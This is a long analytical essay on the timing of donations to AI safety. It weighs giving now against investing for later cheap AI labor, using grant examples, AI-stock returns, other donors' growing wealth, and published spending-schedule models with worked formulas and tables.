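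| $68 million over three years for Epoch AI | Measurements of current models and a reputation for accuracy | Much of the data analysis |
| An initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Interesting leading mathematicians in AI safety | Many of the proofs |

A grant counts as preparation if it would still look worthwhile even if the organization produced nothing useful before crunch time. It counts as ordinary giving if it would still look worthwhile even if the organization closed the day crunch time started. Redwood and Epoch probably meet both conditions, since people use their findings now and will need their experience later. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute are newer, so more of their value depends on what they can do once agents are very capable.

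Manifund is therefore mostly right about grants that build organizations, but not about all grants. Mendel says the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. AI agents will probably soon run such experiments for much less. Mendel encouraged bigger plans and instead gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They then founded the company Theorem, which works on mathematically proving that software does what it should. A donor who made the larger grant later would have had to wait for the company to be built.

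This makes MacAskill's 5% look low for a donor who can find many grants like the second one. Coefficient alone is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, though it is judging its own grants. His estimate of hundreds of millions a year fits if half of that money, or $500 million, buys preparation, but it is too low if nearly all of it does.

### The harm from spending too fast

According to Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discuss two risks of overspending: attracting grifters and distorting the field. Ord similarly warned in 2014 that a movement may lose its values or collapse if it grows too quickly.

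Opportunists are most likely to get funded when grantmakers are in a hurry. Suppose a funder receives 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones, funds all the good ones, and rejects 90% of the bad ones. About 9% of its grants are then bad. If faster reviews lead it to reject only 60% of the bad proposals, that share rises to 29%. If word then spreads that grants are easy to get and the number of bad proposals triples, more than half of the grants are bad. Coefficient says it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, and Mendel says his team won't seriously lower its hiring standard even though it is short of staff.

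Higher pay can also waste a lot of money. Suppose a field employs 100 people at $150,000 each, and a funder doubles everyone's pay to attract ten more. Annual payroll rises from $15 million to $33 million, so each new person costs $1.8 million a year. This could still be worth it for a few exceptional people. Berger says some candidates for his grantmaking jobs could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies, and he is considering higher pay. But salaries are hard to cut once raised, and smaller organizations may lose their staff to richer ones.

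A third risk is training people for work that AI will soon do. If training takes a year, each person costs $150,000 a year, and agents take over the work three years after training starts, the donor pays $450,000 for two useful years, or $225,000 per useful year. If agents take over after 18 months, the donor pays $225,000 for six useful months, a rate of $450,000 per useful year. According to The Counterfactual's essay, most training programs still produce researchers, while the field lacks managers, recruiters and communicators. A donor who expects agents to take over experiments soon should pay to train fewer people to run them and more to design tests, judge results and run organizations.

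## How a reserve grows compared with other donors' money

MacAskill's case for waiting depends heavily on what a donor could earn by investing the money held back. But the donor's influence also depends on how much everyone else gives. If a reserve grows tenfold while total safety funding grows a hundredfold, the donor's share of that funding falls to a tenth of what it was.

### The case for very high returns

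According to Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discuss returns of plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment for a donor who takes transformative AI seriously. Over five years, that would require returns of 58% to 151% a year. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that people who had bet on their own reasoning about the world, including about AI progress, had often done far better than the market. This is fairly weak evidence, because people remember successful bets more than failed ones.

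The top of the range is hard to reach with the best-known companies. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion. A tenfold rise would make it worth $15 trillion, and a hundredfold rise $150 trillion, which is more than the world now produces in a year. A donor hoping for a hundredfold return would need to invest in smaller companies, invest borrowed money, or rely on the economy growing enormously.

MacAskill thinks the market isn't pricing in what AI could do. Some support for this comes from interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors believed either, borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. In a simple model that ignores uncertainty about growth,

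*real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance that money stops mattering + risk aversion × expected growth*

where the real rate is the rate after inflation. With impatience at 1%, no chance that money stops mattering, risk aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors came to expect 10% growth, it would be 11%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it.

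*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and were still lower 15 trading days later. In the paper's model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or some of both. So investors seem to react to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what MacAskill's view would suggest. The study covers only two years and ends before the big advances of 2026.

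Even if interest rates are wrong, AI shares aren't necessarily cheap. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that traders earn money by finding mispriced shares, but nobody pays them to work out whether clients should save less because the world might end. If so, long-term interest rates could be badly wrong while share prices are roughly right. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write that it isn't obvious whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower share prices, because profits might rise but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today.

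### Betting on AI and still losing money

A commenter under Manifund's post argues that if such returns were that easy, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund replies that people who take AI seriously can already see some obvious investments, including Anthropic, the chip designer Nvidia, the memory maker Micron and a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. The commenter owns as many AI investments as they can, but objects to treating the return as known in advance.

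Situational Awareness, a fund that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on rapid AI progress, is a good example of the risk. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), it lost 65% after fees between July and September 2026. It had borrowed to buy more shares, and when prices fell, its banks demanded more cash, which forced it to sell. It was still up 88.5% for the year. $100 invested in January would have been worth about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September.

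Borrowing made the loss worse, but the shares themselves also fell sharply. Faber (2026) reports in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the fund's largest holdings from earlier in the year, including Micron, each fell more than 35% in July. A donor who owned $2 of such shares for every $1 of their own money would have lost at least 70% of that money. AI shares fell again in October.

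An investor can be right about AI without knowing which companies will profit. Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that Aschenbrenner still backs Anthropic but expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over competitors. Nvidia was one of Manifund's obvious investments in August.

High average returns can also exaggerate what a reserve will achieve. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI boom in which the reserve grows 30-fold, and a 70% chance that it grows by only 40%. On average, it grows about tenfold. But most other big safety donors hold AI shares too, so the reserve is largest when theirs are largest. If they hold the same shares as the reserve, the reserve's fraction of all safety money doesn't grow in either case. A donor who holds other assets would gain influence in a crash, when the rest of the field is short of money, although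 a crash might also mean that dangerous AI is further away.

### Whether buying AI shares speeds up AI

Mowshowitz also objects on moral grounds. In a quote in the comments on Manifund's post, he says that investing in AI to give more later would, if anything, accelerate the problem. He doesn't estimate the effect, but a donor can roughly gauge it from how share purchases work.

Someone who buys existing shares on an exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can still help the company if it raises the share price, because the company then gets more money when it next issues shares. Suppose a $1 billion purchase raises Anthropic's total value by $1 billion from $1.5 trillion, an increase of less than 0.07%. If Anthropic later sold $50 billion of new shares, the higher price would bring in about $33 million extra, or roughly three cents for each dollar the donor invested.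 The real effect on the price could be several times larger or almost zero.

When a donor buys newly issued shares, however, all the money goes to the company. A donor who bought $1 billion of the new shares sold in November would have supplied a little under 1% of the money Anthropic raised, though another investor might otherwise have bought them.

A donor who worries about helping AI companies should also worry about spending the reserve on AI labor, since buying $1 billion of inference through an API gives a company $1 billion in revenue. If this worry is enough to rule out buying existing shares, it is probably an even stronger reason not to buy AI labor from the same companies.

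Owning the shares might also make a donor reluctant to fund a campaign to slow AI companies down, because the reserve would lose value if the campaign succeeded.

### From half the money to one percent

Manifund accepts that AI shares could do very well. Its main objection is that other donors' money will grow even faster than a reserve. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year supplies half of a $2 billion total. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, there will be another $100 billion a year from people who own AI shares, which the same tenfold growth will have raised to about $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion will then be about 1% of that year's total, down from half.

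The investment return makes no difference to this result, because everyone earns it:

*later share ÷ share now = (growth of reserve ÷ growth of others' holdings) × (total giving now ÷ later total at today's share prices)*

With Manifund's numbers, that is (10 ÷ 10) × ($2 billion ÷ $100 billion) = 1/50. The result would be the same if every AI share rose a hundredfold instead. To keep half the total, the reserve would have to grow far faster than the AI shares that nearly all the new donors own.

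The weakest assumption is the $100 billion a year. In a July 2026 conversation with Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic donors at perhaps $400 billion (Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*). He thought that giving away around 10% a year, or $40 billion for all causes, was "not a crazy assumption", but stressed that both numbers were very uncertain. Manifund therefore seems to compare safety funding today with giving to every cause later. Even the larger guess of all the money available for safety, almost $100 billion, would cover only one year of giving at the rate Manifund assumes.

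Reich thought the money might arrive much more slowly. Wealthy Americans have tended to give only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Many new donors may also use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately but sets no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger was less worried, because these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replied that the average includes accounts that sit untouched for decades. But he also thought giving could be faster than usual, because people who expect AI to bring an age of abundance may feel compelled to give before it does.

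The table below shows how much these assumptions matter. It starts with $400 billion of new philanthropic assets and adds $1 billion a year from existing donors. The donor could give $1 billion now, which would be half the total, or wait and give $10 billion after everyone's holdings have grown tenfold. The shares going to safety are guesses.

| Share of new assets given each year | Share of that going to safety | Other safety giving per year, at today's share prices | Donor's share after waiting | Fall from 50% |
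|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10% | $1.6 billion | 38% | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 10% | $5 billion | 17% | 3-fold |
| 10% | 25% | $11 billion | 8% | 6-fold |
| Manifund's example | | $99 billion | 1% | 50-fold |

So Manifund is probably right that a waiting donor's share will fall, but it seems more likely to fall by a factor of three to six than by a factor of fifty. The drop could be even smaller if other donors sell their AI stock and buy safer investments. In the second row, the donor's share would be 40% if other donors' holdings grew only threefold while the reserve grew tenfold.

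### How quickly extra money loses value

A falling share matters only if the value of a gift depends on its share of the total. Manifund presents this as a simple model, but it can't be literally true, because if every donor's impact equaled their share, all donors together would achieve as much with $2 billion as with $1 trillion.

A better version uses the value of the next dollar given. According to one spring 2026 estimate, the remaining opportunities in AI safety are several times worse than the average grant, and doubling the rate of spending would make the next dollar about half as valuable as it is now. If every further doubling had the same effect, the value of the next dollar would be inversely proportional to total spending. A small gift's impact would then depend on its share of the total, as Manifund assumes, but the field as a whole would still achieve more as spending grew.

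That estimate is one person's judgment, made without data, and it covers only a doubling from about $1 billion a year. The reasoning is sensible. As a field grows, funders have to accept weaker people and organizations, and even equally good people work on less important problems because others are already working on the most important ones. AI labor could reduce the first problem, since a funder can run many copies of the best agent. It wouldn't help much with the second unless agents also got good at finding new problems.

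Each doubling of spending may cut the value of the next dollar by less than half, since Mendel saw no drop in impact per dollar when his team's grants tripled. But he was judging his own team's work, and its average impact could have held steady while its last few grants got worse.

Small differences in this rate have a very large effect. The table compares giving $1 now with giving $10 later, for a donor too small to affect total safety spending. A result above 1 means waiting does more good. Total safety spending grows from $2 billion to $60 billion a year in the middle column, as in the second row of the previous table. It grows to $1 trillion a year in the last column.

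| Loss in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Spending grows 30-fold | Spending grows 500-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Waiting is a mistake in both columns if the loss is 50%, but worthwhile even in Manifund's trillion-dollar year if the loss is 20%. Nobody has measured the loss rate well enough to rule out either figure.

The table assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of work at both times. Cheap AI labor would let a waiting donor buy more work later, but other donors could buy more too, which lowers the value of each additional unit. If agents make all safety work eight times cheaper and each doubling of work halves the value of the next unit, a dollar buys eight times as many units, each worth an eighth as much, so the donor gains nothing from the lower price. The donor still gains if other donors neglect the work,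 or if a problem needs a fixed amount of work that nobody could afford before.

### Who should give first

Suppose two donors agree on what to fund. One has $1 billion in cash, and the other has $20 billion in Anthropic shares that they can't sell yet. Together they would like to give $3 billion over the next two years and keep $18 billion for later. Only the first donor can give now, and that donor should give the whole billion, because the second donor's shares are already worth more than the amount they want to keep.

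The expected arrival of new donors is the strongest reason for existing safety donors to spend quickly, but it depends on the later donors having similar views. Berger told Asterisk that he expected the donors of well under half of the new money to defer to organizations like his. About half of the money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which will make its own choices. A donor who agrees with Coefficient Giving can expect many others to join them, but shouldn't assume that all the new money will go where they would have sent it.

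*We need unhobbled donors*, a LessWrong post, adds that new funders may not be ready to spend before crunch time if AI advances quickly. It argues that existing donors lose much less by giving too early than too late. But if new donors are slow, fewer donors will be funding work during crunch time, and an experienced donor who kept some money could be one of the few able to use it. Existing donors therefore have reason to give more now while keeping some money in reserve.

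A donor with unusual priorities has more reason to save, because investment returns can increase the donor's influence. Suppose other people give $5 million a year to a field such as population ethics, and that amount stays the same because new donors don't care about the field. A donor who gives $5 million now supplies half of that year's total. If the donor instead invests the money and it grows tenfold, the donor can later supply $50 million of $55 million, or 91%.

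MacAskill's focus on reaching one of the best possible futures fits the case of a donor with an unusual priority fairly well. Carol N adds, in a comment on Manifund's post, that it may be clearer how to influence the future once the intelligence explosion begins. Such a donor still has reason to watch whether others adopt the same priority, since AI safety was also an unusual priority not long ago and other donors may take up this one too.

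Small donors have much less reason to wait than large ones, as MacAskill accepts. One likely explanation is that a large donor's own giving lowers the value of each further dollar they give. Suppose others give $1 billion a year and each doubling of total annual giving halves the value of the next dollar. A donor who adds $10,000 gets the full value for every dollar, while one who adds $9 billion in the same year gets only about a quarter of that value on average, and a tenth on the last dollar. Large donors can avoid much of this loss by spreading their money over several years. A small donor can give everything in the best year, which is probably an early one if total funding is about to rise.

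Small donors can buy AI shares too, so investment returns don't explain the difference. But they usually can't hire staff to prepare for crunch time or negotiate for access to the best models. They also can't be sure that a few thousand dollars will still matter once much richer donors arrive.

### Late bargains and a richer world

Crowding would matter less if the best opportunities appeared late, like the bargains MacAskill expects while institutions are still adjusting to cheap AI labor. For example, a government agency might still budget $50 million for a research program that AI agents could complete for $1 million. A funder who noticed this first could pay the $1 million and get the work done before the agency or another donor did.

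The podcast's main example is the patent system, which MacAskill thinks will stop making sense when intellectual work is abundant. A patent rewards an inventor's expensive research with a temporary monopoly. If AI makes the research cheap, that reward may be much larger than necessary, and a donor could pay for the invention and let anyone use it. MacAskill and Davidson also discuss a world in which only a small elite gets superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. If companies kept the price high, donors might pay for wider access.

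These bargains last only while others are slow. It seems plausible that government agencies and old foundations will be, but many of the new donors made their money in AI and will understand what it can do. They could still spend slowly. Berger compares giving away $40 billion a year to setting up five new Gates Foundations, which would be a huge amount of work for people.

MacAskill and Davidson also consider whether a richer world will have worse opportunities for donors. Reich told Asterisk that if AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need philanthropy by then, so donors who expect this should give sooner. Poverty is the clearest example. Economists often assume that an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If the poorest people's incomes rose tenfold, a reserve that had also grown tenfold would do them no more good than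 the original money would do today.

AI safety could follow the same pattern if governments and companies became rich and worried enough to pay for it themselves. Some things, such as control of distant galaxies (if people can own them), would stay scarce however rich people became. According to the source of the spring 2026 estimate, buying such control looks worse than giving to AI safety today, even for a reserve that grows a hundredfold as a share of world wealth. It could become competitive if safety funding grew enough to use up the better opportunities.

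## Calculating how much to spend each year

Several published models calculate a *spending schedule*, the share of capital a donor should give each year. The main ones date from 2020 to 2022, before anyone could buy much useful research from AI agents. Their results range from 0% to 35% a year.

### A donor who can wait

The economist Philip Trammell studies donors who care as much about the distant future as about today. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that under standard assumptions such donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances. His work builds on a 1928 model by Frank Ramsey. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* explains the simplest version, in which one donor funds a cause alone and tries to maximize

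*total value = ∫ u(c(t)) × e^(−δt) dt*

Here *c(t)* is the amount given at time *t*, and *u* is the good that this amount does. The discount rate *δ* is roughly the chance each year that the money stops being useful, for example because humanity dies out, a government seizes the fund, or its later managers stop caring about the cause. The model also needs the investment return *r* and a number *η* for how fast extra giving loses value. If *η* is 1, doubling a year's giving halves the value of the next dollar. The best plan is then to give the same share of the remaining capital every year:

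*share to give each year = r − (r − δ) ÷ η*

When *η* is 1, the investment return cancels out and the share to spend each year is *δ*. Higher returns would give the donor more money later, but each later dollar would do proportionally less good.

For other values of *η*, returns matter a great deal. Suppose AI investments return 50% a year and *δ* is 10%. The donor should give 30% a year if *η* is 2, 10% if it is 1, and nothing yet if it is 0.8. So very high returns favor saving only if the value of an extra dollar falls slowly as giving grows. If it falls quickly, a donor who expects to be rich later should give more now.

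In an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell estimated that the effective altruism movement was giving away about 5% of its assets a year, which would be right if *δ* were 5%. He thought that was a little high, but gave about a one in three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended saving less.

The discount rate is the most outdated input. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* used forecasts from 2020 and put the yearly chance of AI making money useless between 0.1% and 3%. A donor who now thinks there is a 50% chance of that happening within seven years should use about 10%, and at *η* = 1 should give about 10% a year. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is an important but brief opportunity to spend. He added that AI could make savings more valuable by finding better uses for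 them.

Trammell's 2020 paper lets the cost of doing good change over time, so it can represent AI labor as a fall in the price of research. But when *η* is 1, this fall doesn't change the spending schedule. If research becomes 30 times cheaper, the value of giving *c* dollars rises from log(*c*) to log(30 × *c*), which equals log(30) + log(*c*). The extra log(30) is the same however much the donor gives that year, so the donor has no reason to move money to that year from others.

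The simple model also leaves out other donors. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) examines donors who fund the same cause with different discount rates. In the simplest cases, the patient donors give nothing early and the impatient ones give nothing later. In the interview, Trammell advised that a donor who thinks the field is spending too fast should save everything, and one who thinks it is spending too slowly should save nothing. MacAskill and Manifund could both accept that rule and still disagree, because they differ on how much the field should spend now.

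Some of the debate about patient giving applies poorly to AI safety. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* argues that interest rates are high partly because most investors are impatient, so a patient donor gains by waiting. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, replies with the example of a donor who gives $10 billion to poor people now and lets them invest it at 7% themselves. Both arguments mainly concern giving over about a century, and a donor with a few years before crunch time has more urgent concerns.

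### Dickens and the date of AGI

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, modeled AI directly. Donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If donors have paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and they can spend whatever money is left on other good things. Otherwise everyone dies. The donors try to maximize

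*expected value = average of (1 if research was sufficient, 0 if not) × log(money left)*

The model has six inputs: starting capital, the investment return, and a median and a spread for both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed.

If the median date is 2050, donors should spend at most about 3% a year, peaking near that date. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if the median is ten years away, they should spend only 5% a year in the first decade.

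These low rates depend partly on how the model values leftover money. William Kiely objected in the comments that if friendly AGI arrives, the future will be enormously valuable whether or not donors have money left, so they should just maximize the chance of friendly AGI. Dickens replied that an earlier draft had done that. In that draft, the best strategy was also to spend faster when AGI was near, but it used a much larger share of the budget each decade and sometimes all of it at once. He changed the objective because the draft gave donors nothing else to spend money on, which made heavy spending on safety too obvious a result.

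Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. He lists this as a simplification. It was unrealistic for human researchers, but it is fairly close to what people now hope for from AI agents. His model leaves out falling prices, because it assumes that the amount of money needed to make AGI safe doesn't change over time. When a commenter asked about labor, Dickens said it could be saved only by converting it into capital and back, which might be inefficient. Saving money for AI labor is a bet that converting capital into labor will become easy.

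By May 2026 he had a different model and a much higher answer. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, considers how fast to give away his own donor-advised fund if money stops mattering after the *singularity*, the point where AI transforms the world. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount every year until then. Since he doesn't, he divides the money among the possible dates:

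*share of starting wealth to give in year T = sum, over every possible year t from T onward, of (chance the singularity comes in year t ÷ t)*

If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, the donor puts half the money on a five-year plan, spending 20% of it a year, and the other half on a ten-year plan, spending 10% of it a year. In total, they spend 15% of their starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread, the donor spends around 20% in the first year and less later.

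The 2026 model assumes that equal giving is best instead of deriving it, and it leaves out investment returns. One commenter called this a serious omission because AI-focused hedge funds might earn 50 to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few very good years are weak evidence of more to come, and that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. He generally assumes a 5% return after inflation, which would barely change the model's result.

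### Cook and Corlouer's larger model

The most detailed calculation comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. A single funder controls all the money for AI safety and tries to maximize the chance that AGI goes well:

*objective = ∫ (chance that AGI arrives at t) × (chance of success if it does) × e^(−dt) dt*

The last term is a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes. The funder can buy *research* or *influence* over AI developers, and invests the rest. With the published settings, the stocks of money, research and influence change each year as follows:

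*change in money = return × money − spending on research − spending on influence*

*change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × research*

*change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × influence^0.3 × competition − 0.25 × influence*

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns. Doubling research spending, for instance, adds only 23% more research in that year. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades faster. The competition term falls as more groups try to influence the same companies. Research and influence combine into a measure of preparedness, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve:

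*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − midpoint)))*

where *l* sets how steep the curve is. A computer then searches for the best schedule. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

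The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. If AGI is near, the funder has to spend quickly to move up the curve. If AGI is far off, early spending on a hard problem barely raises the chance of success, so the funder saves until it can afford to reach the steep part.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was then spending at most 3% a year. In a version of their model with random values for most inputs, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6%. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These lower rates probably summarize what they believed in 2022 better than the 35%, which requires both a short deadline and a hard problem.

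The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes only five. Trammell said the model was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes the calculation a game theory problem that is much harder to solve. Cook thought that treating donors as one big funder was a good enough approximation, because most AI safety donors share a goal.

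Trammell also thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. His example was the *fire alarm*, an optional period just before AGI when the funder knows it is coming and can spend some of the remaining money. Cook and Corlouer gave research spending in that period an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, to make late money less useful. But whether a lower exponent means less research depends on the units. If spending of $500 million is entered in millions, as 500, the lower exponent cuts research to about a fifth, because 500^0.05 is about a fifth of 500^0.3. If it is entered in billions, as 0.5, the lower exponent makes late money more useful, because 0.5^0.05 is larger than 0.5^0.3. Cook accepted the criticism and said he would use a single exponent and a multiplier in future. He pointed out that the main results assume no fire alarm spending, so this error does not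 affect them.

Another commenter thought that spending so much faster would clearly be a terrible idea, perhaps because the movement would get a reputation for wasting money. The model doesn't include that harm, and it assumes an endless supply of projects that get gradually worse, while in practice a funder may run out of good ones.

The fire alarm is also the only part of the model that comes close to representing AI labor. Cook and Corlouer mention that AI assistants may speed up research, and suggest that users who expect this turn on the fire alarm and set its returns high. They set the returns low themselves, with an exponent of 0.05. At that exponent, a 30-fold fall in the price of research would produce only 19% more of it, compared with 2.8 times as much at 0.3. They expected the most useful late work to happen inside secure AI companies, where outside money could do little. Cook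 has since written that the model does not include labor and covers automated science only crudely. He guesses that money will most likely be useless after superintelligence, which favors giving more aggressively.

Other inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer started with $4 billion for AI safety, a share of a total that included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks later. The guesses from spring 2026 are 10 to 25 times that amount. In the model, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share each year, because it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve right away. A median date of 2030 was eight years away then and is about four years away now. Both changes are reasons to spend faster, though cheap AI labor could be a reason to slow down.

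| Model | Best yearly giving | Can money buy cheaper AI labor? |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell | Equal to the discount rate, if *η* is 1 | Yes, as a falling price |
| Dickens, 2021 | 0 to 5% | No, the cost of research is fixed |
| Dickens, 2026 | About 20% of starting wealth at first | No |
| Cook and Corlouer | 5 to 35% | Only with the fire alarm on |

MacAskill's 5% by the end of 2029 is about 1.7% a year. Manifund's 30 to 50% is roughly 11 to 21% of the remaining money each year, if the money earns nothing. The newer models' rates are closer to Manifund's, but none of these models tests the main reason for waiting, that research will become much cheaper.

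### A simple test for waiting

The illustrative formula below also accounts for that fall in price. It compares giving one dollar now with investing it and buying research at a single later date. Its inputs are round guesses.

One unit of research is the amount a dollar buys today, and it has a value of 1. If the donor invests the dollar instead, it grows to *G* dollars. Research becomes *E* times cheaper in the meantime, so the donor can then buy *G* × *E* units.

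Those later units are worth less, because other donors are buying research too. If all safety spending grows *s*-fold and research is *E* times cheaper for everyone, the field buys *s* × *E* times as much research as today. Let *R* be the total research the field buys in a year, and suppose the value of one more unit is proportional to *R*^(−*n*). Each later unit is then worth (*s* × *E*)^(−*n*) times as much as a unit bought today.

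Finally, let *p* be the chance that the donor can use the money in time, on work that people can trust. Multiplying everything together gives

*value of waiting = p × G × E × (s × E)^(−n) = p × G × E^(1−n) × s^(−n)*

The donor should wait if the result is above 1.

The number *n* plays the same role as *η* in Trammell's model. Doubling the field's research halves the value of the next unit if *n* is 1, and cuts that value by 29% if *n* is 0.5.

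This example uses *p* = 0.5, *G* = 10, *E* = 30 and *s* = 50. Tenfold growth is the low end of Forethought's range. A 30-fold fall in price is a little less than today's ratio between the hourly cost of a researcher and that of an AI agent whose work isn't checked. Fifty-fold growth in spending is between the two middle cases for how much new donors might give.

- At *n* = 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 10 × √30 ÷ √50 = 3.9, so waiting is almost four times as good as giving now.
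- At *n* = 1, it is 0.5 × 10 ÷ 50 = 0.1, so giving now is ten times as good as waiting.

*E* does not appear in the second calculation because *E*^(1−*n*) equals 1 when *n* is 1. A price fall that every donor gets is therefore no reason to save when *n* is 1, and it makes waiting worse when *n* is above 1.

The fall in price matters again if only some donors can use it. Suppose one donor buys research from AI agents while other funders keep paying people at today's prices. The field's research then grows only about *s*-fold, and the formula becomes *p* × *G* × *E* × *s*^(−*n*). Even at *n* = 1, with *p* = 0.5, *G* = 10, *E* = 30 and *s* = 50, the result is 3. A donor who learns to buy and check AI research before others do can therefore gain a lot from waiting, but only until the others catch up.

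With the original numbers, the two options are equal at *n* = 0.69. Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research corresponds roughly to *n* = 0.7, because if output grows as spending^0.3, the value of the next dollar falls as spending^(−0.7). At *n* = 0.7 the result is 0.9, almost a tie. The exponent of 0.3 was a quick guess from 2022, but the near tie shows that a reasonable value of *n* can leave the answer in doubt.

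Including the cost of checking the agents' work makes waiting less attractive. If every ten agent-hours require an hour of human review, *E* is about 8 instead of 30. The result then falls to 2.0 at *n* = 0.5 and 0.6 at *n* = 0.7, but stays at 0.1 at *n* = 1.

### How the answer changes with *p* and *s*

The table keeps *G* at 10 and *E* at 30.

| Chance the money is useful (*p*) | Growth of all safety spending (*s*) | Result at *n* = 0.5 | Result at *n* = 1 |
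|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5× | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 50× | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 500× | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 5× | 12 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50× | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 500× | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 5× | 20 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 50× | 6.2 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 500× | 2.0 | 0.016 |

At *n* = 0.5, waiting is usually better. If spending grows 50-fold, a donor needs only a 13% chance of being able to use the money well for waiting to be the better choice. Waiting is slightly better even in Manifund's example, where spending grows 500-fold, if *p* is 50%.

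At *n* = 1 the formula reduces to *p* × *G* ÷ *s*, and the reserve has to grow much faster than total safety spending. That is plausible mainly for a donor whose cause will receive little of the new money, since *s* should count only spending on work that competes with the donor's own.

*n* is therefore the most useful thing to learn, and better forecasts of AI prices are much less useful to a donor who doesn't know *n*. A funder could estimate *n* by comparing the results of its best grants with those of the last grants it approved in years when its budget grew quickly.

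### Purchases that can't wait

The test assumes that a donor can buy the same thing later, which is false for work that has to start early, such as stockpiling and election campaigns. For these purchases *p* is close to zero, and AI may not make them cheaper. Averaging them with experiments that agents can run in a day would give a misleading answer for both.

*We need unhobbled donors* argues that the discount rate on spending is extremely high, because a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 can't. This is true of some political work but not of routine experiments. A donor should set aside money for work that has to start early and apply the test only to the rest.

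Some early purchases also raise *p* for the rest of the reserve. Suppose a donor with $1 billion has a 40% chance of being able to use it well. If the donor spends $50 million on tests, reviewers and access to models, and this raises the chance to 50%, the expected amount put to good use rises from $400 million to $475 million. The donor breaks even if the chance rises to just over 42%. MacAskill thinks this kind of spending will often look best, but the formula leaves out this benefit because it treats *p* as fixed.

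### Why uncertainty favors a mix

The test applies to one extra dollar, but a large donor gives enough to change the result. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, and other donors give $1 billion now and $50 billion at the later date. The donor should move money between the two dates until the last dollar does equal good at both, or until all the money goes to one date. With *p*, *G* and *E* as before, the donor does the most good by giving nothing now if *n* = 0.5, $2 billion if *n* = 0.7, and $9.7 billion if *n* = 1.

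Nobody knows *n* that precisely. The next table shows how much four plans would achieve, as a percentage of what the best plan would have achieved, if the donor is wrong about *n*.

| Given now | *n* = 0.5 | *n* = 0.7 | *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 93% | 23% |
| $2 billion | 89% | 100% | 66% |
| $5 billion | 67% | 93% | 89% |
| $9.7 billion | 20% | 60% | 100% |

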